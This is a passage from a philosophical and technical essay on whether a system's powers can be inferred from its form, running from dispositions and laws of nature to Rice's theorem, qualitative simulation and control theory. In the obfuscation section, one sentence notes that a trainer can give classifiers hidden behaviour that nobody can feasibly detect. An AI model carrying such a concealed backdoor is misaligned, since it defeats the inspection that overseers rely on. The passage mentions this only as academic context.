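He left two problems open. First, the exploding system is still logically possible, and he thought it shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring that the recorded states be causally relevant, but didn't work out either idea. Second, the demand for separate regions may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves data to wherever there is free space, so no fixed region corresponds to a given component. But if we drop the demand, any system that implements the version without parts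 also implements the version with parts, so the extra structure adds no constraint.

Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account isn't general enough and still doesn't block the triviality arguments. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues instead that we can accept that every system implements every computation without making implementation trivial. Once the context supplies a particular way of regarding a system, whether the system implements a given computation when regarded that way is a substantive question. This suits an engineer, who knows which voltages count as 0 and 1, but is less useful to someone who wants the presence of a mind not to depend on how anyone regards the system.

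Other critics doubt that transitions which never happen should matter to a mind. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues only for the weaker claim that every open system implements an automaton's trace over a finite period. Tim Maudlin asked in 1989 what would happen if someone blocked a machine part that was idle but would have acted in other circumstances. The block changes what the machine would have done, and so which automaton it implements, but it hardly seems able to change the machine's conscious experience. Chalmers acknowledged that Maudlin's argument needs a full treatment of its own. Even if the objection holds for consciousness, it doesn't apply to powers, because a power concerns what would happen.

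### Laws of nature

Something has to make the strong conditionals true. Chalmers says the transitions must be lawful, as gravity is. Any two bodies with mass attract each other, whereas a pattern that held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of unusual conditions wouldn't count as a law. Philosophers disagree about whether laws are something extra that gives things their powers, or merely describe how things behave because of powers they have by nature.

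Categoricalism is the view that basic properties are qualities with no powers built in. On this view, an object with mass resists being pushed only because of laws about mass. Bauer (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Powers and the 3d Account*, contrasts a quality, which "is what it is", with a power, which "is what it can do".

David Armstrong and David Lewis were both categoricalists, but they disagreed about what a law is. For Armstrong, laws are relations between universals, the properties that many things can share. He called powers "subsequent to, and nothing more than, these laws" (quoted in Buckareff 2021, *Disentangling Dispositions from Powers*). For Lewis, laws are the regularities in the summary of the world's whole history that best balances simplicity and informativeness.

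Putnam's record of a rock doesn't fix what the rock would do, but if Lewis is right, a complete record of everything that ever happens would fix the laws and so everything's powers. For Armstrong, even that record isn't enough, because the same events could happen under different laws. Lewis's record would also have to use the right vocabulary, because anyone free to group states as Putnam did could find regularities everywhere. Lewis met this need by holding that some properties are objectively natural and others, such as being in *r*₁ or *r*₃, are not. Chalmers was unwilling to rely on that kind of distinction.

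Dispositional essentialists hold that at least some basic properties are powers. Brian Ellis thought that properties such as charge are powers but spatial arrangement is not, while Alexander Bird defends the view that all basic properties are powers. If dispositional essentialists are right, resisting acceleration is part of what mass is, so nothing that behaved differently could be mass. Charged particles would also attract or repel each other because of their charge, without separate laws to make them do so.

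An argument for this view is that, if categoricalism is true, we could never find out what a property is. If charge gets its role only from the laws, then charge and some other property could have completely swapped roles, and no experiment would detect the difference. A categoricalist can accept this and say that there are facts we cannot know.

One objection to the view that all properties are pure powers is that a world of pure powers seems to contain nothing for the powers to act on. If each property is only a power to change other properties, which are themselves only powers, we learn how the properties are related but not what any of them is. Newman's objection may then apply again. Bird answers that the network of relations could distinguish the powers if its pattern had no symmetry. In a ring of four acquaintances every position is like every other, but in a sufficiently irregular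 network each position is unique. This shows how one power could differ from another, but it doesn't by itself answer Newman, who would ask what relation the network consists of. Bird has to reply that one power's bringing about another is a real relation and not a list of pairs.

Bauer defends pure powers by arguing that each power carries information about what it is a power to do, so its identity doesn't come only from its place in a network. If he is right, an informational description and a description of powers would coincide at the most basic level. Bauer acknowledges that this is one of the more speculative parts of his theory.

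C. B. Martin and John Heil defend a third view, that every property is both a quality and a power. A ball's roundness is part of what the ball is like, and it also makes the ball able to roll. These are two descriptions of one property, so nothing can have the quality without the power. A critic can ask what the word "quality" adds if it never refers to anything separate from the power, and Buckareff cites an argument that some versions of this view don't really differ from the theory of pure powers.

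The dispute doesn't seem possible to settle by observation. Bauer thinks the world would look the same on all three views and that each may well be compatible with the best science. He prefers powers because he thinks they explain more.

### Whether every disposition has a separate basis

Categoricalists tend to think that every disposition has an underlying quality that causes its manifestations. In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argued for a strong version of this idea, on which every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and itself causes nothing.

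The argument that dispositions have a basis starts from a fragile glass that breaks when struck. The same blow would leave a steel cup intact, so some property of the glass must also have contributed to the breaking. The glass would have had that property even if nothing had hit it. Prior and colleagues extended the claim to irreducibly chancy dispositions, where the basis would give the manifestation some probability instead of guaranteeing it.

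One argument for distinguishing a disposition from its basis is that different things can have the same disposition on different bases. Suppose one fragile object breaks easily because of the weak bonds between its molecules, and another because of the way its crystals are arranged. If fragility were identical with both the bonding and the arrangement, those two would be identical with each other, which they aren't. Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, sympathise with this argument and make the same point about the power to cause sleep, which opioids share with other substances. The argument suggests that to be fragile is to have *some* property that makes a thing break when struck.

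One can then easily argue that dispositions cause nothing. The weak bonds and the blow are enough to break the glass, so its fragility is not a further cause.

Armstrong resisted the argument by identifying each thing's fragility with its basis in that thing, such as the bonding in a glass or the arrangement of crystals in another object. This restores fragility's causal role but makes it harder to say what all fragile things have in common.

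Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, accepts that dispositions are distinct from their bases but argues that they can still be causes. One objection he considers goes back to Molière, who mocked a doctor for explaining that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The objection is that if "fragile" simply means "breaks when dropped", then "it broke because it was fragile" is true by definition and can't describe a cause. Kistler answers that the definition holds only under ordinary conditions. A fragile vase might survive a fall onto a floor mounted on springs, so it isn't true by definition that it breaks on a particular occasion. Fragility can also be a cause even though it lasts for years and the breaking takes an instant, just as a constant voltage across a wire helps to cause the current.

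Dispositional essentialists can grant that every disposition needs a basis but deny that the basis must be something other than the disposition itself. An electron has no known parts. When it repels another electron, some property must be responsible, and that property is its charge. The argument from the broken glass doesn't rule out that charge is itself a power. The argument from different bases doesn't apply here either, since there is no evidence that different electrons owe their charge to different underlying structures. The thesis that every disposition has a distinct basis therefore seems well supported for glasses and locks but not for the most basic particles.

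The claim that a power has a basis matters more for inferring powers from form than the claim that the basis is distinct. If a lock's power to open at 471 depends on its notches, an inspector can look for the notches, even if another lock has the same power because of a row of magnets.

### Powers that depend on the surroundings

Even a full description of a thing and the laws of nature may leave out some of its powers. In *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, Hoffman defends the principle that a physical object with a disposition necessarily has it in virtue of some intrinsic characteristic. He considers an objection from J. L. Mackie, who thought two objects could have all the same intrinsic properties but different dispositions.

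Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that extrinsic dispositions are common. She calls a disposition extrinsic if perfect duplicates under the same laws could differ in whether they have it. Adding a duplicate to Shoemaker's example of a front-door key gives such a case. Suppose two houses have identical doors, locks and keys. If one owner changes her lock, her key can no longer open her door, while her neighbour's can still open his, although the keys are still identical.

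Weight is another of McKitrick's examples, if we understand it as the disposition to press down a scale. A bag of sand that moves a spring scale to 60 kilograms on Earth would move it to about 10 on the Moon, although the sand is the same. Vulnerability is a third, since a town may become less vulnerable when an allied army camps nearby, even if nothing changes within its walls.

These powers look like dispositions by the usual tests. Each has a typical manifestation and circumstances that trigger it, a thing can have it without ever showing it, and a conditional states what would happen in those circumstances. Anyone who denies that the key's power to open her door is a disposition has to say which further test it fails. Requiring dispositions to be intrinsic would only assume the answer.

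McKitrick can agree that the key still has its intrinsic power to open locks of a certain type. That doesn't rule out an extrinsic power, which is the one the owner standing outside her house cares about. Appealing to an intrinsic power is also less natural for vulnerability. We could say that the town keeps a power to fall to attackers whom no army opposes, but that isn't what "vulnerable" means.

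This may explain part of the disagreement about masks. A glass in packing material remains fragile, and Lewis insisted that its duplicates must be fragile too, but the packed glass is no longer very vulnerable to being dropped. If "fragile" ignores the packing and "vulnerable" takes it into account, Lewis and his opponents are each describing a real property. Hoffman's principle also holds in a weaker form, since the key's shape is intrinsic but is only part of what gives the key the power to open the door.

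An extrinsic power becomes intrinsic if we describe a larger system. The key and the door together have a power that doesn't depend on anything else in the street. For weight, the larger system has to include a planet. How much to include depends on the power, and a description of the key alone doesn't show what else is needed.

### What an engineer could infer from a drawing

Suppose an engineer has a complete and accurate description of the working lock, down to the smallest particle, and wants to know whether it would open at 471. What else she needs depends on which of these philosophers is right.

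| Position | What she needs besides the description | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | The laws of nature | Even a complete history of the world leaves them open |
| Lewis | The laws of nature | A complete history of the world would fix them |
| Ellis and Bird | Nothing, for intrinsic powers | The basic powers are already part of the description |
| Martin and Heil | Nothing, for intrinsic powers | Each quality is also a power |
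| McKitrick | The surroundings, for extrinsic powers | Duplicates in different places can differ |

McKitrick's point is compatible with each of the other views. On all of these views, two locks alike in every respect, under the same laws and in the same surroundings, would have the same powers. The views disagree about how much of what determines those powers belongs to the lock itself.

Ellis and Bird appear to give the engineer the easiest task, but only because their complete description includes more than form. If charge is a power, then describing a particle as charged says something about what it would do. If the engineer leaves out all such properties, only the arrangement of the particles remains, and no one could tell from that whether the lock is made of a hard material like steel or a soft one like butter.

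Whichever view she held, she would look up the stiffness of steel, which other people measured by bending it, and combine that figure with the shapes of the cams and the tension of the spring. Her conclusion about the lock would rest partly on its form and partly on powers of its materials that someone had already tested.

If the relevant laws are probabilistic, one can infer only a probability. An atom of strontium-90 decays without any stimulus, and physicists know of nothing in the atom that determines when. Someone who knows what kind of atom it is and the laws that govern it can infer that it has an even chance of decaying within about 29 years, but not whether it will.

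## Deriving behaviour from a program or a parts list

An engineer who has a full drawing of a lock and knows the stiffness of steel still has to work out what the lock will do. Computer programs are the easiest case for studying whether a reliable method exists for such work, because a program's text and input determine its output, assuming a machine runs it.

### Rice's theorem

Suppose a computer with unlimited memory controls a lock. Someone types in a number, the program runs, and the lock opens if the program outputs "open". The program may run forever on some numbers, in which case the lock stays shut. The manufacturer wants a checker, a procedure that reads the text of any such program and always determines in finite time whether at least one number opens the lock.

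Henry Gordon Rice proved in his doctoral dissertation of 1951 that no such checker is possible, and that the same goes for nearly every other question about what programs do. His theorem concerns properties that meet two conditions:

- The property is **semantic**, which means that it depends only on the output, if any, that a program gives for each input. If two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs and run forever on the same inputs, then either both have the property or neither does.
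- The property is **non-trivial**, which means that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no procedure can take the text of an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the program has that property. Examples of such properties are "opens on some number", "stops on every input", "always outputs 0" and "gives the same outputs as this other program".

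The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program *a* ever stops when run on a given input *i*. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure solves it for every *a* and *i*. If one did, we could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. D would then run forever if the program stops, and stop if it runs forever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction.

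Now suppose that someone has a reliable checker for lock programs. It would solve the halting problem as follows:

1. Take any program *a* and any input *i*.
2. Write, but don't run, a new lock program *t*. Whatever number someone types, *t* starts by running *a* on *i*. If that ever finishes, *t* outputs "open" if the number is 471 and "shut" if it isn't.
3. If *a* stops on *i*, the number 471 opens the lock. If *a* runs forever on *i*, *t* never gets any further and no number opens the lock.
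4. Give the text of *t* to the checker. Its answer shows whether *a* stops on *i*.

No program can solve the halting problem, so the checker can't exist. The same argument works for any other semantic property if the last part of *t* runs a program that has the property. This assumes that a program that never stops lacks the property. If such a program has it, we can apply the argument to the property's negation instead.

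### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem excludes only a single procedure that is right about every program's behaviour. It doesn't stop people from inferring a particular program's behaviour from its text, as is sometimes thought. A program consisting of the line "output 'shut'" will never open the lock, and programmers have proved much more interesting facts about much longer programs.

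The behaviour of some short programs is very hard to predict. A few lines of code can search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and open a lock if they find one. To work out whether the lock ever opens, one has to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

The theorem doesn't apply to questions about the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if". It also doesn't apply to some questions about what the program does, such as whether it opens on 471 within a million steps. This property isn't semantic, because two programs with the same outputs can take different numbers of steps. We can check it by running the program for a million steps. An owner who will throw the lock away after ten years may only need to know what it does within a limited number of steps.

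For unrestricted programs, a general procedure can confirm that a program can do something, but not that it can't. For example, we can run a lock program for one step on the first number, then for two steps on each of the first two numbers, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. This search will eventually find a number that opens the lock if there is one, but otherwise it will never end. The Rice–Shapiro theorem, which generalises Rice's, implies that a general procedure can confirm a semantic property only if some finite set of a program's outputs guarantees it. A single opening guarantees that the lock can open, but no finite set of outputs guarantees that it can't.

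Another way round the theorem is to restrict the programs. In some languages, the program fixes how many times each loop will repeat before the loop begins, so every program stops. Some other questions about these programs are still hard to answer. For example, a lock program in such a language could take a number *n*, run some other program for *n* steps, and open if that program has finished. Deciding whether any number opens this lock is as hard as the halting problem.

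Many languages also have type rules, which stop a programmer from, say, adding a number to a word. The compiler, which translates the program for the machine, applies these rules to the text without running it, so it rejects some harmless programs, such as one whose only bad line is in a branch that never runs. Programmers can write notes into a program that amount to a proof that it is correct. Checking such a proof is routine, even when finding it took months.

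### Checking every case

Real computers have limited memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A machine with a finite number of states that runs without new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Running it until it stops or repeats therefore shows whether it ever opens the lock. A neural network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input is also finite, and researchers have proved properties of particular trained networks.

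The difficulty is the number of cases. Each bit of input can be 0 or 1, so *n* bits give 2ⁿ possible inputs. The table shows how long it takes to try them all at a billion per second.

| Input bits | Possible inputs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a millionth of a second |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

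A program that adds two ordinary 32-bit numbers has 64 bits of input, so even something this simple is beyond exhaustive testing.

Even a full description of how a machine works may not give us a quick way to find out what it can do. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes "and", "or" or "not" from bits, and the whole circuit outputs a single bit. Suppose a lock opens when that bit is 1. Deciding whether any input opens it is an NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if we can check a proposed solution quickly, as we can check a code by trying it. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If a problem is NP-complete, a quick method for solving every case of it would yield a quick method for every other problem in NP, including many in scheduling, routing and design. Most computer scientists believe that no such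 method exists.

This claim applies to the worst circuits, and many are much easier. In a circuit for the 471 lock, each dial could have its own group of gates, and a reader could check one group at a time, as an inspector checks the cams. Engineers also have programs that answer questions about circuits with thousands of inputs, because real designs contain regularities that a search can use.

Someone can understand how a lock's circuit works and still be unable to find the code that opens it. Suppose a lock takes two whole numbers greater than 1 and opens if their product is 391. An inspector can soon find 17 and 23. If the target is instead the product of two primes with 300 digits each, the circuit does the same multiplication with larger numbers, but RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to find such primes in a reasonable time. A quick test would still show that the target isn't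 prime, so the inspector could be certain that some pair of numbers opens the lock without being able to find the pair.

### Overestimating what a program can do

An analyser that has to handle any program and finish in a reasonable time can sacrifice precision. It finds a range that is sure to contain every value the program could compute, rather than the exact values. An analysis with this guarantee is called sound.

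Interval analysis does this by replacing each variable with its lowest and highest possible values. If *x* is between *a* and *b*, and *y* is between *c* and *d*, then *x* − *y* is between *a* − *d* and *b* − *c*. If *x* is between 0 and 10 and the program computes *x* − *x*, this rule puts the result between −10 and 10. The result is always 0, but the rule gives a wider range because it treats the two appearances of *x* as if they could have different values.

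Suppose the analyser has to make sure that a program never divides by zero. The table gives its verdict for four divisors, with *x* again between 0 and 10.

| Divisor | Real values | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + 1 | 1 to 11 | 1 to 11 | Safe |
| *x* − 3 | −3 to 7 | −3 to 7 | Perhaps unsafe |
| *x* − *x* + 20 | 20 | 10 to 30 | Safe |
| *x* − *x* + 5 | 5 | −5 to 15 | Perhaps unsafe |

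Both "safe" verdicts are correct, and the analysis's imprecision in the third row is harmless. The warning about *x* − 3 is genuine, since *x* could be 3, but the one about *x* − *x* + 5 is a false alarm because that expression always equals 5.

Loops make the analysis still less precise. If a loop keeps adding 1 to a counter that starts at 0, the analyser finds the ranges 0 to 1, 0 to 2, 0 to 3 and so on, and might have to repeat the loop as many times as the program does. To be sure of finishing, it can widen the range to "0 or more".

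More elaborate methods track relations between variables, such as two variables always being equal. They remove many false alarms but require more computation. Rice's theorem implies that no sound method that always finishes can eliminate all false alarms, because a method that did would answer every question of this kind correctly.

Testing has the opposite fault. Every failure it finds is real, but it can miss others. Showing that a program *can't* do something therefore requires an overestimate of its possible behaviour that still excludes the unwanted behaviour.

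### Describing a part without its job

The definition of a programming language specifies what each line of a program does, but someone has to write down what each part of a machine does. In the early 1980s, de Kleer and Brown built ENVISION at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. The program worked out how a device would behave from a list of its components and connections, looking up each component in a general library of models. They asked how one could tell whether such a program had derived a device's behaviour or whether the people who described the device had already put the answer into the description (de Kleer and Brown, 1982).

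They proposed a rule called no-function-in-structure, under which the laws for a device's parts must not presume how the whole device works. Their example is a light switch. The description "current flows if the switch is on and doesn't flow if it is off" is true of the switches in most offices but not of switches in general. If two switches are connected in series, turning one on does nothing while the other is off. A better description is that current flows only if the switch is closed and there is a potential for current to flow. Similarly, a description of a lock shouldn't call a cam "a disc that lets the bar drop when the dial shows the right digit", because that is true only if the lock has a bar, a spring and two other cams in the right positions.

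People can build infinitely many devices from one set of components, but they can check ENVISION's predictions for only a few of them. The rule is useful because, if none of the library's models depends on a particular device, correct predictions for many different devices give some reason to trust the library with new ones.

ENVISION worked with signs instead of numbers. Its model of a partly open valve was ∂P + ∂A − ∂Q = 0, where ∂P, ∂A and ∂Q are the signs (+, 0 or −) of the changes in the pressure across the valve, the area open to the flow, and the flow. If the area increases and the flow stays the same, the pressure must fall. If the area increases and the pressure falls, the flow could go up, go down or stay the same, because the signs don't show which change is larger. In such cases, ENVISION listed each possibility as a separate interpretation.

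ENVISION could use such models to explain how a pressure regulator keeps the pressure in a pipe nearly constant. A rise in the supply pressure drives more fluid through a valve, which raises the pressure on the output side. That pressure pushes down a diaphragm, which partly closes the valve. The output pressure therefore rises much less than it otherwise would. The models of the valve and the diaphragm include nothing about regulation, so ENVISION derived this behaviour from how the parts are connected.

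Two years later Brown and de Kleer (1984), in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, conceded that nobody could fully obey the rule as they had first phrased it. They wrote that one cannot identify a device's parts and the laws that govern them without making assumptions. Engineering drawings, or even a list of every molecule's position, rest on assumptions about behaviour that might turn out to matter.

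They therefore allowed assumptions that applied to a whole class of devices, not just to the one in question. A model of a hydraulic device may ignore turbulence and fluid compressibility if this is reasonable for hydraulic devices in general. Standard circuit theory assumes that a circuit is small compared with the wavelength of the highest frequency in it. Such an assumption can fail in part of a device, for instance where two wires run close together, and a fault can make it fail anywhere.

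ENVISION derived a device's powers partly from other powers, because the laws in its library already describe what each part would do. An engineer does the same when she looks up the stiffness of steel. The derivation is still a real achievement, because the library contains perhaps a few dozen kinds of part, which can be combined into an unlimited number of devices.

For a narrow class of devices, one can also infer what a device is for. Everett (1999) described CARNOT, a program that correctly identified the function of 49 thermodynamic cycles, the arrangements of pumps, heaters and turbines that power stations and refrigerators use. The 49 included every cycle with a single working substance in a standard textbook. Everett noted that behaviour alone is usually not enough to infer function, because a designer's intentions are social rather than physical facts.

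### Qualitative simulation

ENVISION's three signs are too coarse to distinguish an oscillation that is growing from one that is dying away. *Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 1986) presented QSIM, a more expressive program. QSIM describes each variable by whether it is rising, steady or falling, and by where it stands among a series of landmarks, such as zero, the top of a tank or the highest value the variable has reached so far. The user supplies a starting state and a list of constraints. A constraint might be that one variable is the sum of two others, that one is the rate of change of another, or just that one rises whenever another does.

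QSIM then repeatedly lists the changes each variable could make next (at most four per variable) and discards the combinations that break a constraint. If several combinations remain, the prediction branches. The result is a tree in which each path is one possible history of the device.

Kuipers illustrated this with two tanks joined at the bottom by a thin tube. QSIM isn't given the size of the tanks or the amount of water. It still predicts that after someone pours extra water into tank A, the level in A will fall, the level in B will rise, and both will settle higher than before the water was added. It can't determine the final levels or how long the process takes. Since the constraints fit any pair of connected tanks, a single run covers all of them.

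Kuipers proved that QSIM's tree of predicted behaviours always includes what the device really does, because QSIM starts each step with every possible change and discards only those inconsistent with the constraints. But the tree may also contain behaviours that no device could show.

His counterexample was a mass on a frictionless spring, with position *x*, velocity *v* and acceleration *a*. The constraints are that *v* is the rate of change of *x*, *a* is the rate of change of *v*, and *a* falls as *x* rises and is zero when *x* is zero. Someone pulls the mass out to *x*₀ and lets go. Struss (1988) asked whether, after one oscillation, the mass will return to *x*₀, go past it or turn back before reaching it. QSIM leaves all three possibilities open, and does so again on later oscillations. Some of the histories it predicts have swings that grow in some cycles and shrink in others.

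A short calculation shows that only one answer is possible. Write the acceleration as *a* = −*f*(*x*), where *f* rises with *x* and *f*(0) = 0. Let *F*(*x*) be the area under *f* from 0 to *x*. Then:

- The rate of change of ½*v*² + *F*(*x*) is *va* + *f*(*x*)*v*, which is zero because *a* = −*f*(*x*). The total therefore never changes.
- At the moment of release *v* = 0, so the total is *F*(*x*₀).
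- When the mass next comes to rest on the same side, *v* = 0 again, so *F*(*x*) = *F*(*x*₀). On that side *F* rises with *x*, so *x* must be *x*₀.

The calculation uses only the constraints QSIM already had. QSIM did not derive what followed from them because it processed one step at a time, and nothing in a single step connects the mass's present position with its position one cycle earlier.

### Predictions that no one can weed out

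*Causes of Ineradicable Spurious Predictions in Qualitative Simulation* (Yılmaz and Say, 2006) defines two properties that a simulator should have. It is sound if, for every exact set of equations and starting state that fits its input, at least one of the behaviours it predicts matches the solution. It is complete if every behaviour it predicts matches the solution of at least one such set of equations. De Kleer and Brown had included both properties in their definition of a correct prediction, which required every device that fits the description to behave as one of the interpretations predicts, and every interpretation to be true of some device.

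QSIM is sound but incomplete, and for some years researchers kept finding ways to remove more of its impossible predictions. One class of these arose when a variable appeared twice in a constraint, as in A + Z = A. Algebra shows that Z must be zero, but QSIM accepted other values, for much the same reason that interval analysis gives a wide range for *x* − *x*. Anyone who discovers such a class has to prove that the predictions are impossible, and the proof can then serve as a new test for removing them. Researchers removed the impossible predictions about the spring this way, by making QSIM check that energy is conserved.

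Cem Say and Levent Akın proved in 2003 that this process can never be finished, because every possible sound simulator that uses QSIM's language, not just QSIM and its descendants, predicts impossible behaviour for some input.

Say and Akın's proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method of deciding whether a polynomial equation, such as *x*² + *y*³ = 17*z*, has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians had already proved that there is no such method. Say and Akın showed how to turn any such equation into a device description that contradicts itself if and only if the equation has no solution. A sound and complete simulator would predict nothing for a contradictory description. Checking whether it predicted anything would then reveal whether the equation has a solution, so no such simulator can exist. A sound simulator has to include in its predictions every behaviour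 it can't rule out.

Yılmaz and Say found that a language for describing devices would have to be very weak to avoid the problem. If a description can include switches from one set of constraints to another, as when a tank overflows, the problem remains even if the only constraints are that one variable is the sum of two others and that a variable is constant. Without such switches, the problem remains if the language also includes multiplication and rates of change. Some of their proofs rely on an imaginary computer that can only add one to a number, set a number to zero, and jump to another instruction if two numbers are equal. This is enough to run any program, so questions about devices can be as hard as questions about programs. A language that couldn't distinguish negative numbers from others might avoid the problem, but then the simulator would predict that everything is possible.

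Taşdemir and Say showed in *Provably Spurious Qualitative Simulation Predictions That Just Won't Go Away* that no single sound simulator can remove all the behaviours that can be proved impossible.

A sound simulator is still useful to a designer, because if none of the behaviours it predicts includes an explosion, no device that fits the description will explode. If one does, the designer doesn't know whether the danger is real, just as a programmer doesn't know whether a warning from interval analysis is a false alarm.

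The number of predictions can also be overwhelming. In a chain of variables, each the rate of change of the one before, QSIM may find 2ᵖ possible next states for *p* variables, which is 8 for three variables and more than a million for twenty. De Jong concluded in a review that impossible predictions and the sheer number of predictions had seriously compromised the use of these methods on realistic problems. The number of predictions may have mattered more than the impossibility proofs, because the proofs concern devices that nobody would build.

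### When the behaviour of the parts is not enough

Both ENVISION and QSIM assume that someone can describe what each part does. Watching a part at work in a machine can mislead, however. Smithe and Gavranović (2019), in *Behavioral Mereology*, explain a theory by Brendan Fong, David Jaz Myers and David Spivak in which a part of a system can show only the behaviours that the whole system allows. Outside the system, the part may behave in other ways. For example, someone who has only seen office switches has only seen switches in circuits where nothing else blocked the current.

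In this theory, two behaviours of different parts are compatible if the whole system can do something that includes both. For example, suppose a bicycle's wheel turns at least three times for each turn of the pedals, but can also run on freely. The pedals can turn 60 times a minute and the wheel can turn 100 times a minute, but not both at once, because at that pedal speed the wheel must turn at least 180 times a minute. Separate lists of the possible pedal speeds and wheel speeds would omit this constraint.

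Adam (2017), in *Systems, Generativity and Interactional Effects*, studied such gaps mathematically, with cascading power failures and the spread of epidemics in mind. He describes a system by the part of it that we choose to observe, and writes Φ(*s*) for the observable part of a system *s*. An interactional effect occurs when

Φ(*s*₁ ⊕ *s*₂) ≠ Φ(*s*₁) + Φ(*s*₂).

On the left, the two systems are first connected and then observed. On the right, someone observes them separately and combines the results.

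Two simple devices show how this happens. Each has a dial that pushes a pointer across a table, forwards for positive settings and backwards for negative ones. We choose to observe only which settings leave the pointer where it is. For each device alone, 0 is the only such setting. We then connect both devices to the same pointer.

| How the devices push | Device A alone | Device B alone | Both together |
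|---|---|---|---|
| Along the same line | 0 | 0 | Any pair (*t*, −*t*) |
| At right angles | 0 | 0 | Only (0, 0) |

If the two devices push along the same line, equal and opposite settings cancel, but if they push at right angles, the net push is zero only when both dials are at 0. Observing each device separately gives the same results in both rows, so those results can't determine what the combined device will do.

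Adam states the general rule for matrices, of which these devices are the smallest examples. The kernel of a matrix, written ker, is the set of inputs that it turns into zero, and its image, im, is the set of outputs that it can produce. If C is the matrix that results from placing A and B side by side, then

ker C ≅ ker A ⊕ ker B ⊕ (im A ∩ im B).

The sign ≅ means that the two sides have the same structure, including the same number of dimensions. The last term covers the outputs that both A and B can produce. If the devices push along the same line, this term has one dimension, so the total is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1. If they push at right angles, the last term has zero dimensions.

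When the devices are joined, the full matrices determine everything about C. Adam compares interactional effects to a conjuring trick, which is magic to the audience but not to the magician. These effects appear only when the description of the parts leaves something out. Calling the switch "on" or "off" also leaves something out, because it describes what the switch does in one circuit but not how it would interact with others.

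Adam's main claim is that one can usually calculate which extra information about the parts is needed, and that it tends to be much smaller than a full description of them. For the matrices, it is enough to know the images as well as the kernels. The method is most direct for linear systems, in which the effects of separate inputs add up. He proves that every problem in his framework has a linear version, but that version may not make the calculation easier, and finding one that does is a separate problem.

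### Programs that resist reading

A company that wants to sell software without revealing how it works can use an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but is hard to understand. Ideally, someone reading the rewritten text would learn nothing she couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of her choice.

Cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that having its text is no more useful than being able to run it. For some programs, anyone who has the text, however thoroughly scrambled, can quickly work out a fact that no feasible number of tests would reveal. A tester gets only a list of outputs, while someone with the text has the full procedure for producing every output and can analyse it or use it inside other programs. A description of form can therefore be more informative than any record of behaviour that someone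 could collect in practice.

Even with a program's full text, however, it may be infeasible to work out what the program does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are pairs of lock programs, one that opens on a secret code and one that never opens, that no practical method can tell apart by reading or testing them. The text still determines which program can open, and with unlimited time one could find out by trying every code. The two mechanical locks, by contrast, could be told apart by a glance at the third cam. Cryptographers have similarly shown that the person who trains some classifiers can give them hidden behaviour that nobody else can feasibly detect, even by inspecting all their parameters.

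## What measures of information say about power

If a program's text is too hard to analyse, one might hope to learn about its powers from the amount of information it contains. Two one-line programs for a lock show why this doesn't work:

- "if code = 471, open"
- "if code ≠ 471, open"

One line of a program opens a lock on one code in a thousand, and another line opens it on the remaining 999. Both lines have the same number of characters, and a compression program would shorten them by about the same amount. Conversely, a programmer can add a million characters of comments to either line without changing what it does.

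An amount of information is a single number that a huge variety of texts can share. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits. No compression method can shorten more than half of them by two bits or more, because there are fewer than 2⁹⁹ strings of 98 bits or less to shorten them to. At least 6 × 10²⁹ strings therefore have the same length and almost the same compressibility, yet they could do entirely different things when run as programs.

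### Blind and sighted policies

An amount of information is more useful for judging a system's power if it relates the system to what it acts on. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd asked how much a controller gains by observing what it controls. They measured its success by how much entropy it removes. A thermostat, for example, removes entropy by bringing a room that might be at any of many temperatures close to one of them. Touchette and Lloyd considered the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, but granted that control takes more than this. A faulty thermostat that always heats the room to 40 degrees also removes entropy.

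A policy can remove some entropy without any information about the state of the environment. Earplugs reduce the noise you hear in a train carriage whatever the noise is, whereas noise-cancelling headphones have to detect the noise to produce a sound wave that cancels it. *Proof Explained*, a guide to Touchette and Lloyd's main theorem, calls a policy blind if its action doesn't depend on the state of the environment, and sighted if it does.

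Let X be the state of the environment before the policy acts, A the action, and Y the state afterwards. The policy removes H(X) − H(Y) bits of entropy. Let B be the most that any blind policy could remove, starting from any probability distribution over states. The theorem states that

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A).

Each bit that a policy removes beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of mutual information between its action and the initial state.

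Touchette and Lloyd first derived this from the conservation of entropy in closed systems. Touchette and Lloyd (2001), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a second proof, which treats a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones:

1. Pick one action, *a*, and consider only the occasions on which the policy takes it. Because the policy looks before it acts, the initial states on these occasions have a distribution of their own, with entropy H(X|A=*a*).
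2. A blind policy that always took *a* would get the same results from that distribution. No blind policy can remove more than B bits, so H(X|A=*a*) − H(Y|A=*a*) ≤ B.
3. The same is true of every action. Averaging over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, gives H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
4. Learning which action the policy took can't, on average, increase uncertainty about the final state. Therefore H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − B.
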